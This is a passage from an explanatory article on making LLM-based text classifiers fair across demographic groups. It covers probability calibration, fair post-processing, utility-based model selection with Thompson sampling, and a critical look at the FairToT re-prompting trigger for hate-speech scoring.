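If a model gives a comment a 30% chance of being toxic and a 90% chance of mentioning Islam, multiplying gives a 27% chance that it is toxic and mentions Islam, 63% that it is benign and mentions Islam, 3% that it is toxic without mentioning Islam, and 7% that it is neither. This assumes that label and group are independent given the text, which is reasonable when the text makes the group obvious. Otherwise, the engineer can ask the model about the group once for each possible label, for example "If this person earns more than $50,000, what is their race?"

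Calibration matters because a prompted model's raw probabilities can change with the prompt's wording and may not match how common each label is in the engineer's data. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that turns the raw probabilities into better estimates of the true label and group. The method therefore requires labelled texts. For each of the two text datasets, they used 20,000 for training and another 20,000 for validation, all with group labels. The classifier doesn't need these labels once it is in use.

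The experiments used GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and three open models: two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The small classifiers used MinDiff, LinearPost or, for tasks with two labels, another in-processing method. All of this is post-processing with respect to the language model, because that model never changes. For some randomly chosen texts, the baseline replaces the classifier's prediction with the most common label, which narrows any gap but lowers accuracy. The fair classifiers generally had better trade-off curves than this baseline, including on the biographies and comments, and the method worked with both GPT-4o and the open models. More capable language models tended to give better results.

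On the biographies, the most accurate classifier in the experiments had an uncorrected gap of 49 points between men and women for at least one combination of true and predicted occupation. On Civil Comments, the corresponding figure was 0.7 points, but that figure weights each group's gap by its share of all the comments. If benign comments about one religion make up 5% of the data and have an FPR 10 points above the average, they add only 0.5 points. A classifier can therefore score low on this measure and still have gaps as large as those in PaLM 2.

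For the open models, the researchers could also train the same fair classifiers on the full vectors. The probabilities usually gave better results, probably because there were fewer numbers to learn from. On census records written out as text, each person had four probabilities, while each vector from the smaller Llama model had 4,096 numbers. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the probabilities worked best. Their results stopped improving as the data grew, and with enough examples the vectors did better.

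### Does the model need to predict the group?

When the researchers repeated the experiments without the questions about group, the results got worse in nearly all cases. The exceptions included some on both text datasets.

For the biographies, the occupation probabilities already indicate the person's sex. If "nurse" and "dietitian" get higher probabilities than "surgeon", the biography is probably a woman's. A simple classifier could infer sex from these 28 probabilities with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 99.6% when it also had the answers about sex. The group questions also added little on a dataset of criminal defendants, but there it was because the model was poor at inferring race from the record.

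Neither explanation fits Civil Comments well. A single toxicity score contains little information about which religion a comment mentions, and a language model should find such mentions easily. The weighted gap may have been too small for the extra information to make a difference. An engineer could start with the label question alone, which takes one query per comment instead of six, and add the others if the gap remains too large.

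The method is optimal only if the language model's probabilities are the true ones, given the text, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. True probabilities would contain everything needed to build the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness goal, for much the same reason that accurate scores make separate thresholds optimal. Calibration can correct probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, but it can't restore information that the model's answers left out. That fits the finding that the full vectors did better once there was enough data.

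### When token probabilities are missing

Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The GPT-4o service returned the top 20, but the biographies cover 28 occupations. The researchers gave each missing occupation a log probability of −50, which treats it as practically impossible. If a service returns no probabilities, an engineer can run the same prompt several times with some randomness and count the answers, or prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

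Stated confidence is unreliable for some models. Wang and Song asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 with every answer. These ratings distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.925 for GLM but only 0.778 for MiniMax, which gave 84% of its errors a confidence of at least 0.9. Confidence in wrong answers also didn't differ systematically between groups, so sending the least confident decisions to a moderator would not close the gap for women.

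### Choosing among models

An engineer who can't change a closed model can still choose a different one. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, rate each model by its accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness and the cost of using it:

U = accuracy − λ × gap − cost

The gap in their experiments is the difference between groups in the share of texts flagged, or in the mix of predicted occupations. Both are forms of demographic parity. One dataset has the answers of 56 language models, mostly from 2020 to 2023, to 2,000 Civil Comments texts, half of which mention Black people and half white people. The table shows how the choice depends on λ when cost is the same for all models.

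| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | U, λ = 0 | U, λ = 0.2 | U, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RedPajama-INCITE-Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 71.2% | 2.0 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| Four models with no gap | 70.6% | 0.0 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The four models in the last row almost certainly gave the same answer every time. They were 70.6% accurate with no gap, and a filter that never flags anything would score the same because 29.4% of the texts are toxic. Only six of the 56 models were more than 70.6% accurate. The formula still ranks these four first once λ exceeds about 0.3, so an engineer should exclude models that miss most of the abuse before using any such formula.

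The biographies have a similar problem. Of 16 small open models, Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate at 74.6%, with a gap of 23.5 points. The model with the smallest gap, 13.3 points, was only 28.7% accurate. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap here, because the men and women in the biographies differ in occupation, so a large λ rewards errors that hide this difference. Kher and colleagues note that the formula also works with gaps in error rates, which would avoid penalising correct predictions.

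Running every candidate on a large labelled test set can be expensive, so the researchers use Thompson sampling to choose between the models while they are in use. For each model, the software keeps a range of plausible values for its accuracy and for the rate at which it flags each group. When a text arrives, the software draws a random value from each range, calculates U for each model and uses the model with the highest result. It then narrows that model's ranges as the outcomes come in. A model that has had little use has wide ranges, so its U is occasionally high enough for it to be chosen again.

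With λ at 0, after 50,000 texts drawn from the toxicity data, the models the method had used were on average 1.9 points less accurate than the best one, compared with 16.7 points when the software used all models in turn. But at 10,000 texts or fewer from the same data, a simpler rule that mostly uses whichever model looks best so far did better at most values of λ. The method also learns more slowly when one group is rare, since it must estimate that group's flagging rate from few texts. It needs each text's group label and, eventually, its true label.

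### Deciding when to ask again

Asking a model to reconsider every comment would add cost and delay, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose doing it only when a group's name seems to affect the score. Their system, FairToT, puts different groups into the same sentence and asks the model for a probability of hate each time. It calculates the variance of these scores for the sentence, θ_S, and an average variance for the groups across many sentences, θ_E. The second request follows if

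0.5 × min(θ_S, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × θ_E ≥ 0.35

The second prompt tells the model to ignore which group the sentence names and to give all versions of the sentence probabilities within 0.02 of each other. In the researchers' example, probabilities of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for Black people, white people and immigrants become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

But this example would not trigger a second request under the formula. The variance of the three original scores is 0.0063, which contributes 0.013 to the total. The highest average θ_E reported for GPT-3.5-Turbo before correction is 0.24, which adds 0.12. The sum is far below 0.35, so the rule would miss differences large enough to change many moderation decisions.

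In tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average variance within a sentence fell from as much as 0.12 to about 0.00007. An average that low is possible only if nearly every sentence in the results went through the second prompt, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the trigger picks the right cases. The models followed that prompt's instructions to make their scores equal and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to successive scores so that they weren't all identical. Those three numbers have a variance of 0.000067, which accounts for almost all the variation that remained.

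Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they evaluated only sentences that imply hatred. A model that gave every version of these sentences a low score would look just as fair while missing all the hatred. Like identity swapping, the prompt also has a weakness with stereotypes, where equal scores can be wrong. To find out whether a second request helps, an engineer would need to compare error rates with and without it on a test set that includes harmless comments.
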